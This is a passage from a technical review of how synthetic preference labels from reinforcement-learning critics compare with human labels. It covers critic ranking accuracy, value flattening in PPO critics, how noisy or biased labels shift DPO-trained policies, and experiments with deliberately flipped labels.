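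A critic learns from actions the policy has taken, so it has to extrapolate to actions never tried in a given state, and its errors there are likely to differ from one action to the next. This affects every synthetic pair in DFA, because one of the two actions comes from a different state. For example, the coffee robot may have moved slowly from a position two centimetres higher, where its elbow cleared the edge of the table. The same movement from the present position might hit the edge, and the critic would have no data showing this.

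Borrowing from the nearest stored state keeps the extrapolation short if that state is close, which is more likely for a pendulum than for a humanoid, whose state takes many more numbers to describe. Similar states also tend to produce similar actions, so many of DFA's pairs may be near-ties, which the critic often misranks but with little harm from each error. Khorasani and colleagues report neither the distances between states nor the value gaps between actions, so it is hard to tell which errors dominate.

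### Tests that compare actions in one state

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) ran the most direct test of a Q-critic as a labeller in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*. They wanted to train a language model to run the ventilation and cooling of four office zones in a simulator, and considered scoring its proposed actions with the critic of a TD3 controller they had already trained. To check the critic, they took 30 moments from three simulated summer days and had the language model propose 16 settings of the dampers, valve and fan at each. Removing invalid and duplicate proposals left 470. For each proposal, they restored the simulator to the moment it was proposed for, applied the settings for five minutes and let the TD3 controller run the building until 18:00. The simulator is deterministic, so a single run gave the exact return.

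Across all 470 actions, the critic's estimates correlated at 0.9995 with the true returns. However, the critic correctly ranked only 69.0% of pairs of actions from the same moment. It picked the best action at 7 of the 30 moments, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

Both results can hold because most of the variation in return is unrelated to the action. At 08:20 the building has nearly ten hours of rewards and penalties ahead, and at 17:20 it has 40 minutes. A critic could predict much of this variation from the time of day alone. But a label compares two actions at the same moment, so the time of day doesn't help the critic rank them. The ranking depends only on the small effect of using different settings for five minutes.

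If the true gaps and the critic's errors both follow bell curves, an accuracy of 69% means the typical error in the difference is about 1.5 times the typical gap. The wrong labels would then fall mostly on smaller gaps. They would make up 31% of all labels but about 22% of the total value at stake, which is still a substantial loss.

A critic that labelled pairs for its own policy might do better. Shioda and colleagues measured how far each proposal lay from a sample of the TD3 controller's own states and actions, and 77% lay further out than 95% of that sample did from one another. The critic was therefore scoring many actions unlike any it had been trained on, though they note that this doesn't prove extrapolation caused the errors. The critic also received only sensor readings, whereas the exact returns depended on the simulator's full internal state, and the test covered only one critic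 in one building. Still, a developer who uses an existing critic to label a different model's actions, as Shioda and colleagues planned to, would face the same problem.

A critic can still rank actions well when it extrapolates. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) tested critics on a problem with a known answer, in which a point takes a step towards a goal and an action's value is minus the remaining distance. The training data contained only steps up to a certain length, but the test candidates included longer ones. A twin Q-critic trained on temporal-difference targets kept choosing nearly the best candidate, even as the number of candidates grew. Critics trained to recognise which goals tend to follow which actions did worse as candidates were added, choosing actions with higher scores but lower true values. DFA's critic is more similar to the twin Q-critic. However, value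 changes smoothly with distance in this problem, which makes extrapolation unusually easy. It is harder for a robot arm near the edge of a table, where value can change abruptly.

The remaining same-state tests involve Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Its critic estimates the value of a state, $V(s)$, not an action. To rank actions with it, one can add each action's immediate reward to the critic's estimate for the next state.

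In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) did this in a simulated market. A broker takes orders from clients and decides how fast to trade away the resulting position. The game has a mathematical solution, so they knew the right trading speed at every moment. At each of 120 states, they compared speeds 10 units above and 10 units below the policy's choice, on a scale from −100 to 100. They estimated the true difference by simulating each option 32 times, using the same random market movements for both.

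The critic ranked 62 of the 120 pairs correctly, or 51.7%. Of the 71 pairs for which the simulations showed a clear winner, it ranked 35 correctly, or 49.3%. With only 71 pairs, the uncertainty is about 12 percentage points either way, so the critic may have been slightly better than chance but probably did not match the air-conditioning critic's 69%. Yet its explained variance, the usual check on a critic, was 0.93 out of 1.

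A critic can have a high explained variance and still produce useless labels, for much the same reason as with the 0.9995 correlation. An explained variance of 0.93 leaves an error of about 26% of the standard deviation of returns. The broker makes 5,000 decisions per session, so a single one barely affects the total. Suppose two trading speeds differ in value by 1% of that standard deviation. At the same explained variance, the critic mislabels 49% of such pairs if its errors for the two resulting states are independent, and about 20% if the errors have a correlation of 0.999.

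The broker's policy also learned badly, with average payoffs of roughly −6 to −7 against 0.13 for the known solution, and a typical error of about 20 units. In a simpler version of the market, with an informed trader as the only client, the error after PPO was about 5.5 units. It fell to about 2 when Wong and Campajola trained the same kind of network directly on the correct speeds. They call the critic's poor rankings a "plausible" cause of the failure in the full market. That caution seems fair, since they didn't test whether a better critic would have fixed the policy.

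Language models trained on mathematics show a similar pattern. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) examined the PPO critic of DeepSeekMath 7B by sampling five next steps from the same point in a solution and estimating the value of each from 256 completions. For most of training, the critic rated the best step highest at close to the chance rate of 20%, and it improved only slightly. Its explained variance was also high, between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks.

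Kazemnejad and colleagues also estimated the value of each state by averaging the results of only nine completions from it, and this method consistently picked out the best of the five steps with high accuracy. Although they found that most steps hardly change the chance of solving the problem, at least some of the differences among these five were therefore large enough to detect, and the critic missed them. Training with these averages in place of the critic also produced better policies, and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

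### Tests that follow a single answer

Two 2026 studies of newer language models examined successive states instead of competing actions. They estimated the chance of success at several points along a finished answer and checked whether the critic's estimates rose and fell in the right places. When a model writes text, the next state is the old one plus the new words, so the change in value shows how much better or worse those words were than the model's average continuation. This is related to ranking two actions but differs from it, because the critic never has to compare two possible continuations from the same point.

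Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *TPPO* on Qwen3-8B-Base at five stages of PPO training. At each stage, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems. The team estimated the chance of success at nine points in every answer by sampling 128 continuations from each point. In one answer, the model wrongly stated that the only solution of an equation was $x = 0$. Across that step, the sampling estimate of the chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by about 4.

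Over all the answers, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last. More training had made it slightly worse than a coin toss, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the later figure.

Wang and colleagues then changed how the critic builds its estimates. A standard critic produces a separate value at every point. Theirs gives each new token (a word or part of a word) a score, adds up the scores so far and converts the total to a probability. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which each token shifts the log-odds of success by an amount that depends on how much more common it is in successful continuations than in failed ones. To isolate the effect, they trained different critics on answers from the same fixed policy:

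| Critic | Direction correct, all measurable changes | Direction correct, clearer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared-error loss | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy loss | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy loss | 52.71% | 53.94% |

The new critic improves direction accuracy by about two to three percentage points. Yet policies trained with it scored higher on mathematics benchmarks than those trained with ordinary PPO, by an average of 7.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for the 8-billion one. The gap in direction accuracy was also wider in those runs, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four stages, but the critic that helped produce these gains was still wrong nearly half the time.

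PPO can still work when the critic ranks two actions wrongly because the critic only supplies a baseline. In these experiments, each token's training signal is the final result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the critic's estimate at that point. A bad baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction, because the result comes from checking the answer. It may also help that the critic's estimates were closer to the true chances of success at every position tested.

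*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, by Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), suggests why standard critics miss these changes. In their tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, the true chance of success often jumped between neighbouring points in an answer, while the critic's estimates stayed almost flat. They call this value flattening. They also found it in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, by comparing the critic's estimates with the true values. When they enlarged the grid but kept the training settings the same, the estimates became smoother and less accurate.

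They propose two causes. The first is that PPO gives the critic the same target, the final result $R$, at every point in an answer. For estimates $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. For example, if a correct answer has two points where the true chances of success were 0.2 and 0.8, estimating those values gives an average squared error of 0.34, while estimating 0.5 at both points gives 0.25. Given enough answers and a flexible enough network, the true values would still give the lowest average error, since most continuations from the first point would fail. With limited data, the flat estimates have an advantage. The other proposed cause is that neighbouring points share nearly all their text, so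 thousands of almost identical updates push their estimates in the same direction.

If this is right, training the critic at fewer points should help. It did when Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus one near the end of very long answers. The average mathematics score rose from 37.60% to 45.57% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.50% to 50.51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The spacing of the points mattered, since three points chosen at random gave 36.59%, slightly below ordinary PPO.

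Flattening would also hurt a critic that labels pairs. Shrinking every gap to a quarter of its true size leaves the rankings unchanged but lets smaller errors reverse them. With a true gap of 0.8 and $t$ at 0.4, the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 31%.

The same critics can be quite good at telling one complete answer from another. In the flattening study, PPO's critic became better during training at separating correct from incorrect answers, even as its estimates varied less within each answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a PPO critic's value at the last token as a measure of confidence in the whole answer, and found it a strong baseline. Some of this skill may come from recognising easy problems, which doesn't help when comparing two answers to the same problem. Such a critic might still label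 pairs of complete answers better than pairs of single steps, because complete answers differ more in value.

### What carries over to DFA

Most of these results come from PPO, whose critic estimates state values, while DFA's labels come from Q-values. Applying them to DFA is an inference, stronger for some results than for others. The penalty on variation within an answer depends on giving every point the same target. A Q-critic trained by temporal differences has a different target at each step, so that cause of flattening should mostly disappear. It also takes the action as an input, so it can learn the action's effect directly rather than through small changes in the next state. The mismatch of scale, however, applies to any critic. If single actions have small effects and states differ widely in value, a critic can eliminate most of its training error without learning to rank actions,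 as the air-conditioning result shows for a Q-critic.

A bad ranking also does more harm in DFA than in PPO. When PPO's critic is wrong, the policy still learns from the real outcome of each attempt. In DFA's synthetic pairs, real rewards affect the policy only through the critic, and the label records only which action the critic ranked higher. A critic with 50% accuracy would give PPO a poor baseline, but it would make DFA's synthetic labels no better than random.

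DFA nevertheless matched or beat SAC on all six control tasks, so its labels can't have been very bad. Even a fairly noisy critic could produce this result if most of its errors were between actions of nearly equal value and changed from one step to the next. The TD3 critic in the air-conditioning study had been good enough to train its own controller, which used 4.5% less electricity than a standard rule-based one and kept temperatures and air quality within limits more often. The critic failed when it had to rank another model's actions. DFA's critic ranks actions from its own policy's history, which is a more favourable setting. The comparison with SAC is also a weak test of the labels, because SAC relies on a critic trained in the same way. If both critics misranked the same actions, both policies would perform worse, and DFA could still match SAC.

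Better rankings don't guarantee a better policy either, because even a perfect label only identifies the better of two actions, and both may be poor. After rejecting the critic, Shioda and colleagues trained their language model on the exact returns from the simulator. In one run of 200 steps, neither its proposals nor its control of the building improved. Tests suggested that the model couldn't predict how a setting would change temperature and air quality, so it rarely proposed actions worth much reinforcement.

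Nobody has reported how often DFA's own labels are right, although this would be easy to measure in the simulators that Khorasani and colleagues used. An experimenter could restore a stored state, take each of the two actions in turn, let the current policy continue, and compare the returns with the critic's label. Each action would need several runs because the policy acts partly at random. About 400 pairs would be enough to estimate the accuracy to within five percentage points, and repeating the test during training would show how quickly the early errors become less frequent.

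## How a wrong label changes the policy

The effect of a wrong label depends first on the other labels for the same pair. Suppose people prefer action A to action B with probability $h$, and a synthetic labeller marks A as better with probability $q$. Human labels carry a share $1-w$ of the total weight and synthetic labels a share $w$. With $m$ as the policy's margin for A over B, its implied preference probability is $p = \sigma(\alpha m)$, and the average loss on this pair is

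$$\mathcal{L} = -P\log p - (1-P)\log(1-p), \qquad P = (1-w)h + wq$$

The derivative with respect to $\alpha m$ is $p - P$, so the loss is lowest when $p = P$. The policy's target is simply the weighted average of the human and synthetic label probabilities. (The same holds for DPO.)

### Noise weakens a preference and bias can reverse it

Suppose 80% of people prefer A in a pair, and a synthetic labeller would agree with people except that it flips 40% of its labels at random. A then wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the labels. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the general version for DPO: random flips at a rate $f$ below one half move the best-fitting probability from $P$ to $P + (1-2P)f$. A flip rate of 40% is at the top of the range they cite from earlier studies, which found between 20% and 40% noise in preference data.

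A policy trained only on these labels still favours A, but the log-odds shrink from 1.39 to 0.24. The effect on its behaviour depends on $\alpha$. With only two actions and $\alpha = 1$, the policy chooses A 56% of the time, compared with 80% under clean labels. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it chooses A 77% of the time, compared with 99.9%.

Random flips also make strong and mild preferences look alike. If 99% of people prefer one option to another, flipping 40% of the labels reduces that to about 60%, barely above the 56% for A. But the flips shrink every pair's distance from 50% by the same factor, so anyone who knows the flip rate can recover the original preference rate. For A, this is (0.56 − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.8. Some noise remedies rely on this regularity. For example, cDPO, which is summarised in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026),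 uses the noise rate to turn hard labels into soft ones.

Now suppose the synthetic labels come from a critic that always ranks this pair wrongly. Then $q$ is 0 and the target is $0.8(1-w)$, which falls below one half once synthetic labels exceed 37.5% of the weight. If all labels count equally, 600 wrong synthetic labels are enough to cancel 1,000 human ones, and any more will reverse the policy's preference. In general, the order reverses when $w$ exceeds $(h-0.5)/(h-q)$, provided that people favour A and the synthetic labels favour B:

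| People who prefer A | Reversal threshold if the critic always labels B as better | Reversal threshold if it labels B as better 69% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 34% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 61% |
| 95% | 47% | 70% |

The last column uses the Bradley-Terry probability for a Q-gap of 0.8. Softer labels let the human labels outweigh the critic's at a higher $w$. But three synthetic labels for every human one already put $w$ at 75%, above every threshold in the table, and a developer who wants cheap labels will probably collect many more than three per human label.

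Collecting more labels helps when the errors are random but hurts when they are biased. With 100 labels and 40% random flips, A wins the majority about 87% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does. If an always-wrong critic supplies 40% of the labels instead, the target is 48%, and A wins the majority about 21% of the time with 100 labels but only about 2% of the time with 1,000. A larger replay buffer likewise reduces the variance due to a finite buffer, another term in the error analysis of *Policy as Data*, but doesn't correct a mistake that the critic makes every time.

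The disagreement rate in a dataset doesn't show which case applies. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a separate reward model to score the answers in five open DPO datasets. In four of them, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs may be mislabeled, some may be near-ties, and the reward model may be wrong about others.

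### Why wrong labels pull harder as the policy improves

When the policy trains on one label, the gradient on the margin is proportional to the probability the policy gives the opposite label. Suppose A is the correct label and the policy gives it 80%. A correct label then raises the margin with a weight of 0.2, and a wrong label lowers it with a weight of 0.8. Four correct labels therefore balance one wrong one, so the policy settles at 80% when 80% of the labels favour A.

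If the policy has learned from other pairs to favor the truly better option with 95% confidence, a wrong label pulls 19 times as hard as a correct one. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and the policy gives 90% probability to the truly better option in every pair. In every thousand labels, the 900 correct ones contribute a total pull of 90 (900 × 0.1) and the 100 wrong ones also contribute 90 (100 × 0.9), so the wrong labels supply half of the pull.

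DPO gives a label more weight the more strongly the policy contradicts it. This is useful when the label is right and the policy is wrong, because the policy corrects its worst mistakes first, but the loss gives the same extra weight to a wrong label that contradicts a correct policy. Liang and colleagues replace this weighting with one that reduces a label's weight when the policy strongly contradicts it. That should help if the policy is mostly right and the label errors are scattered. However, if a biased critic has already taught the policy the wrong preference, the human labels will be the ones that contradict it, and the new weighting would suppress them.

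Wrong labels are also hard to find by looking for pairs with a high loss. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better answer in each pair and 30% of labels are flipped. The best-fitting policy assigns a probability of 54% to the better answer, and so to a correct label, and 46% to a wrong one. Liang and colleagues show that a correctly labelled pair is guaranteed a lower loss than a wrongly labelled one only if the policy is already within 4 percentage points of these probabilities on both pairs. A policy halfway through training is unlikely to be that accurate.

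All of this assumes that labels for the same comparison can balance one another. In most datasets each pair has only one label, and a flexible model can fit each label separately. Its target for a mislabelled pair is then complete confidence in the wrong answer, rather than 56% or 48%. Early in training, patterns that many pairs share should dominate because their effects add up. Once the policy has learned those patterns, most of the remaining loss comes from pairs that don't fit them, and a large enough network can reduce it by memorising details of individual pairs. Something similar happened in the image-classification experiment described earlier, where errors grew when the network saw the same random label on many passes.

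Memorising a label error does little damage if it affects only that pair, but the details the model memorised may recur elsewhere. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a theoretical analysis by Im and Li in which noisier feedback increases the risk of errors on new data. Memorisation limits how far random noise averages out, because more labels help only to the extent that the model combines evidence from similar pairs.

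### How an error reaches pairs with no wrong label

A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so an update on one pair changes others too. For a small gradient step on pair $u$ with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the margin on another pair $v$ is approximately

$$\Delta m_v \approx \eta\,\alpha\,\sigma(-\alpha m_u)\,\nabla m_u \cdot \nabla m_v$$

The first part is the pull from the label on $u$. The dot product measures how much the two margins depend on the same parameters in the same way. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) derives a fuller version of this for models that process both images and text.

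Suppose the coffee robot's margin for moving fast is a general speed parameter plus a parameter specific to the drink. The margin is $\theta_{\text{speed}} + \theta_{\text{coffee}}$ with coffee and $\theta_{\text{speed}} + \theta_{\text{soup}}$ with soup. A wrong label favouring the fast movement with coffee raises $\theta_{\text{speed}}$ and $\theta_{\text{coffee}}$ by $\delta$ each. The coffee margin therefore rises by $2\delta$ and the soup margin by $\delta$, even if nobody has labelled a pair involving soup.

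The effects of correct labels spread in the same way, so human labels on soup can help repair an error about coffee. Random errors on different pairs tend to push the speed parameter up about as often as down, but a critic that always undervalues slow movement pushes it up every time. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that understanding DPO requires tracking how these influences accumulate across examples and repeated passes through the data.

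Probability taken from a rejected answer can also end up on an answer that nobody labelled. In the DPO example at the start, the policy moved from 0.2 to 0.3 on the preferred answer and from 0.2 to 0.1 on the rejected one, for a margin of 1.10. A policy that moves to 0.15 and 0.05 has the same margin and loss, but the preferred answer has become less likely, and the total probability of all other answers has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. This is known as likelihood displacement or the squeezing effect. A single update can cause it when answers share parameters, but not when the policy has a separately adjustable score for each answer, because raising one score and lowering another then always makes the first answer more likely.

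*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) traces the damage to rejected answers that are already very unlikely. Pushing them down further teaches the policy little about the preference, but it can still shift the probabilities of other answers in harmful ways. When a label is wrong, training pushes down the better answer and may not even make the worse one more likely. A developer who monitors only the margin would miss both problems, because the margin measures how well the policy has learned the labels, including the wrong ones.

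### When a careful person and an accurate critic disagree

Human and synthetic labels can conflict consistently without anyone making a mistake, because people and critics may be judging different things even when they agree about the reward.

Much work on learning from preferences assumes that people compare short stretches of behaviour by the sum of the rewards within them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. One car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first has lost no reward, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer it, though most would presumably prefer the second.

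They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. For a stretch of behaviour, this is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the best possible policy takes over afterwards and $V^*$ is the value of the state under that policy. The behaviour with the lower regret is more likely to win, with probabilities given by the usual logistic function. For two single actions in the same state, $V^*$ cancels, and the preference depends only on the difference in $Q^*$. Apart from the entropy bonus, this is what the DFA theorem assumes.

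To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare stretches of a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. Participants learned the rules and played the game before comparing stretches. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret's advantage is modest, since these losses correspond to giving the participant's actual choice a typical probability of about 57% with regret and 54% with summed reward.

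A critic avoids the mistake in the car example because its Q-value includes the later crash. But that Q-value is usually based on the current policy choosing the later actions, while the regret model assumes the best possible continuation. Suppose the coffee robot can carry the cup through a narrow gap between two chairs and reach the table one step later, or go around them and reach it three steps later. With perfect control, the gap is worth 9 and the detour 7.3. If the current policy hits a chair and drops the cup half the time in the gap, the gap is worth 4.5. A person who judges by regret prefers the gap, but even a perfectly accurate critic ranks the detour higher.

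Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, give an exact expression for this difference when the goal includes a penalty for drifting from a reference policy:

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \lambda D(s,a)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on divergence, and $D(s,a)$ is how far the policy $\pi$ will diverge from the best policy after taking action $a$, with later steps discounted. An accurate critic therefore ranks two actions in the opposite order from $Q^*$ when the better action leads to enough extra divergence. In the coffee example, the robot's future behaviour differs most from the ideal in the gap, where it needs a skill it hasn't learned.

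This disagreement could disappear with practice, because the critic will prefer the gap too once the robot drops the cup there less than about 19% of the time. However, the critic's labels train the policy to take the detour, so the robot may never get that practice. A more accurate critic wouldn't help, because the current one already judges the current policy correctly.

People may not imagine an ideal continuation when they judge behaviour. The delivery experiment compared regret with summed reward, so it didn't test whether people judge by value under the robot's current policy. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) defines regret differently, subtracting the value of an action under the policy that produced the behaviour. If people judge this way, they would agree with an accurate critic about new behaviour, but conflicts would arise when stored human labels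 concern an older policy. The paper illustrates this with two states, one of which looks better if a weak policy continues from there and the other if the best policy does. A learner that doesn't know which policy produced each example may attribute the conflict to chance in the environment, so the paper recommends recording the policy alongside each label.

Kim and colleagues used a similar definition to train language models. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method won 36.6% of comparisons on a standard chatbot benchmark after a correction for length, compared with 23.9% for DPO. This supports regret as a training method but is weak evidence of how people judge, since both the training preferences and the benchmark verdicts were synthetic. KTO, which doesn't use regret, also did slightly better than their method on another chatbot benchmark, Arena-Hard.

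People's judgements may depend partly on what they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and labelling interfaces that steer people towards a chosen preference model. A developer could similarly ask annotators to compare actions given what the robot can currently do. That would bring their labels closer to the critic's, but it might discard useful information about what the robot should learn to do.

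### Mistaking advantage for reward

A developer can also misinterpret human preferences when building the critic. Suppose the developer fits a reward model to human labels, trains a critic on that reward and uses the critic to label more pairs. If people judge by regret, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, instead of a reward. The advantage already includes the future consequences of each action, but the critic adds up advantages as though they were rewards.

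*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that using the learned advantage as a reward does not change the set of best policies if the advantage is exact. The best action in every state then has an advantage of zero, and all others are negative. A policy's total reward therefore cannot exceed zero, and it reaches zero only if the policy always takes the best action.

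A policy trained with a learned advantage as its reward can learn the wrong behavior if the advantage has errors. Suppose a robot is meant to deliver coffee, and its estimated advantages for stepping left and stepping right are both 0.05 when they should be zero or below. Without discounting, the robot can collect 0.1 for each left-right cycle and has no reason to deliver the coffee. If every loop has a negative total instead, the robot has an incentive to end the episode as soon as it can, even if the outcome is bad.

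The effect was highly predictable in small grid worlds. Across 1,080 training runs, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned advantage as reward with choosing the action that has the highest advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop, together with whether the best policy should end the episode or continue, correctly predicted which method would do better. In the other two, both methods were nearly optimal.

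If the two behaviours in every pair have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the learned score for every step doesn't change any predicted preference, so preference labels alone often can't correct such an error. The constant can still change whether a long episode scores higher than a short one. Including steps after an episode ends, each with a score of zero, moved the highest advantage in each state closer to zero but didn't completely remove the error.

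When human preferences become the reward for a critic, the critic's synthetic labels could be consistently wrong even if every human label was sound and the critic had learned its target perfectly. DPO and DFA's human-only training avoid this step because they apply human labels directly to the policy.

### When correct labels reverse a preference

Even if no label is wrong, mixing can also change the policy by changing how many labels each pair has. This happens when the policy is too limited to match the preference probability for every pair separately. It then has to compromise, and pairs with more labels have more influence on the result. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the compromise can reverse a preference even with unlimited data that fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

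In one example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting with all three equally likely. Making either of the first two answers more likely makes the other less likely, so the policy can't rank both above the third. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises $\theta$ to make the first more likely. This makes the second answer, which is the best, less likely, and the policy's average reward falls below its starting value.

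Suppose a developer has 100 human comparisons for each of the three possible pairs, and the labels match the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly. With $\beta$ at 1, the best-fitting policy gives the second answer a probability of about 48%. If a synthetic labeller then adds 900 equally accurate comparisons of the first and third answers, the probability of the second answer drops to about 21% and that of the first rises to 47%. The average reward falls from 2.17 to 1.90, which is below its value of 2 before training. With equal counts for the other two pairs, the first answer overtakes the second and the average reward drops below 2 once there are about 3.65 times as many comparisons of the first and third answers as of each other pair.

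A large language model is far more flexible than this, but it still has too few parameters to set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO, a modified loss that gives each answer in the training data an adjustable offset to account for preferences the policy can't represent. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, before training on a general preference dataset. It answered 27.1% correctly after training with DPO and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. This suggests that the limit matters in practice, although the offsets might also help by absorbing noisy labels.

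Mixing can create the same problem even for a policy stored as a table, which has no such limits. Suppose human labels follow Bradley-Terry with values of 4, 2 and 0 for actions A, B and C, and synthetic labels do so with values of 0, 2 and 0. With equal weights, A and B each beat the other half the time, but B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C only 74% of the time. Under DFA's loss, a policy that fits the even split between A and B must also give them equal win rates over C, so no policy can match all three figures. Which policy fits best depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

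The number of times each pair appears in a mixed dataset is partly accidental. Human comparisons depend on which options the developer shows to annotators, and DFA's synthetic ones depend on which states lie closest together in the replay buffer. Khorasani and colleagues suggest reducing the number of common pairs or weighting each pair by the inverse of its frequency in the batch. In the three-answer example, equalising the counts would bring the best answer back to 48%. This is harder for a robot with continuous movements, because the same two actions almost never come up twice, so the developer must first decide which pairs are similar enough to count as the same.

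## What experiments with flipped labels show

Random label errors weaken the preference a policy learns, but the policy still favors the better answer as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. To measure the effect in practice, several teams have flipped a known share of the labels in preference data and trained language models on the altered data.

### How far performance falls

Gao and colleagues had the most controlled set-up. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, T5-Large, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The team paired the answers, labelled each pair using the reward model's scores, and corrupted the labels at rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained the small model on these labels with DPO, using 5 to 10 random seeds per setting. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset)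 and giving helpful answers in a dialogue. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but was slightly harmful at 50%, where the labels are random.

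A sample-size result in *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) helps to explain this shape. For a simplified class of policies, matching what can be learned from clean labels takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are flipped. A noisy dataset is then equivalent to a clean one with 64% as many labels at 10% flips, 36% at 20%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. If Gao and colleagues used all 93,000 training prompts for summarisation, they had about 370,000 pairs. These would be equivalent to roughly 15,000 clean pairs at 40% flips, which may still be plenty, but to fewer than 4,000 at 45%.

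Other teams found smaller declines. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2 3B for one pass over 20,000 pairs from HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6%. Both rates are averages over ten rounds of generating answers, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) also used HH, with an older model, and Liang and colleagues tested two models on three datasets. Both teams used GPT-4 as the judge.

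| Study | Model | Training data | Opponent | DPO win rate, no added flips | DPO win rate, 40% flips | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B | HH | Reference answer | 84.5% | 79.6% | 4.9 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | Reference answer | 60.3% | 55.5% | 4.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | HH | Dataset's preferred answer | 54.4% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
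| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | Older OpenAI model | 90.6% | 82.7% | 7.9 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | UltraFeedback | Older OpenAI model | 60.5% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Alpaca Comparison | Older OpenAI model | 69.8% | 65.8% | 4.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Alpaca Comparison | Older OpenAI model | 51.1% | 44.7% | 6.3 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | TL;DR | Dataset's preferred summary | 63.0% | 49.6% | 13.4 |
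| Liang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | TL;DR | Dataset's preferred summary | 56.8% | 35.2% | 21.6 |

Both large drops are in summarisation, which Liang and colleagues consider more objective than dialogue and therefore more sensitive to noise. The other drops are all between 4 and 8 points.

These datasets contained errors before anyone flipped a label. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% at random brings the error rate to 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45%. The last two win-rate columns would then correspond to 25% and 45% on Gao and colleagues' scale, which makes the small drops more surprising.

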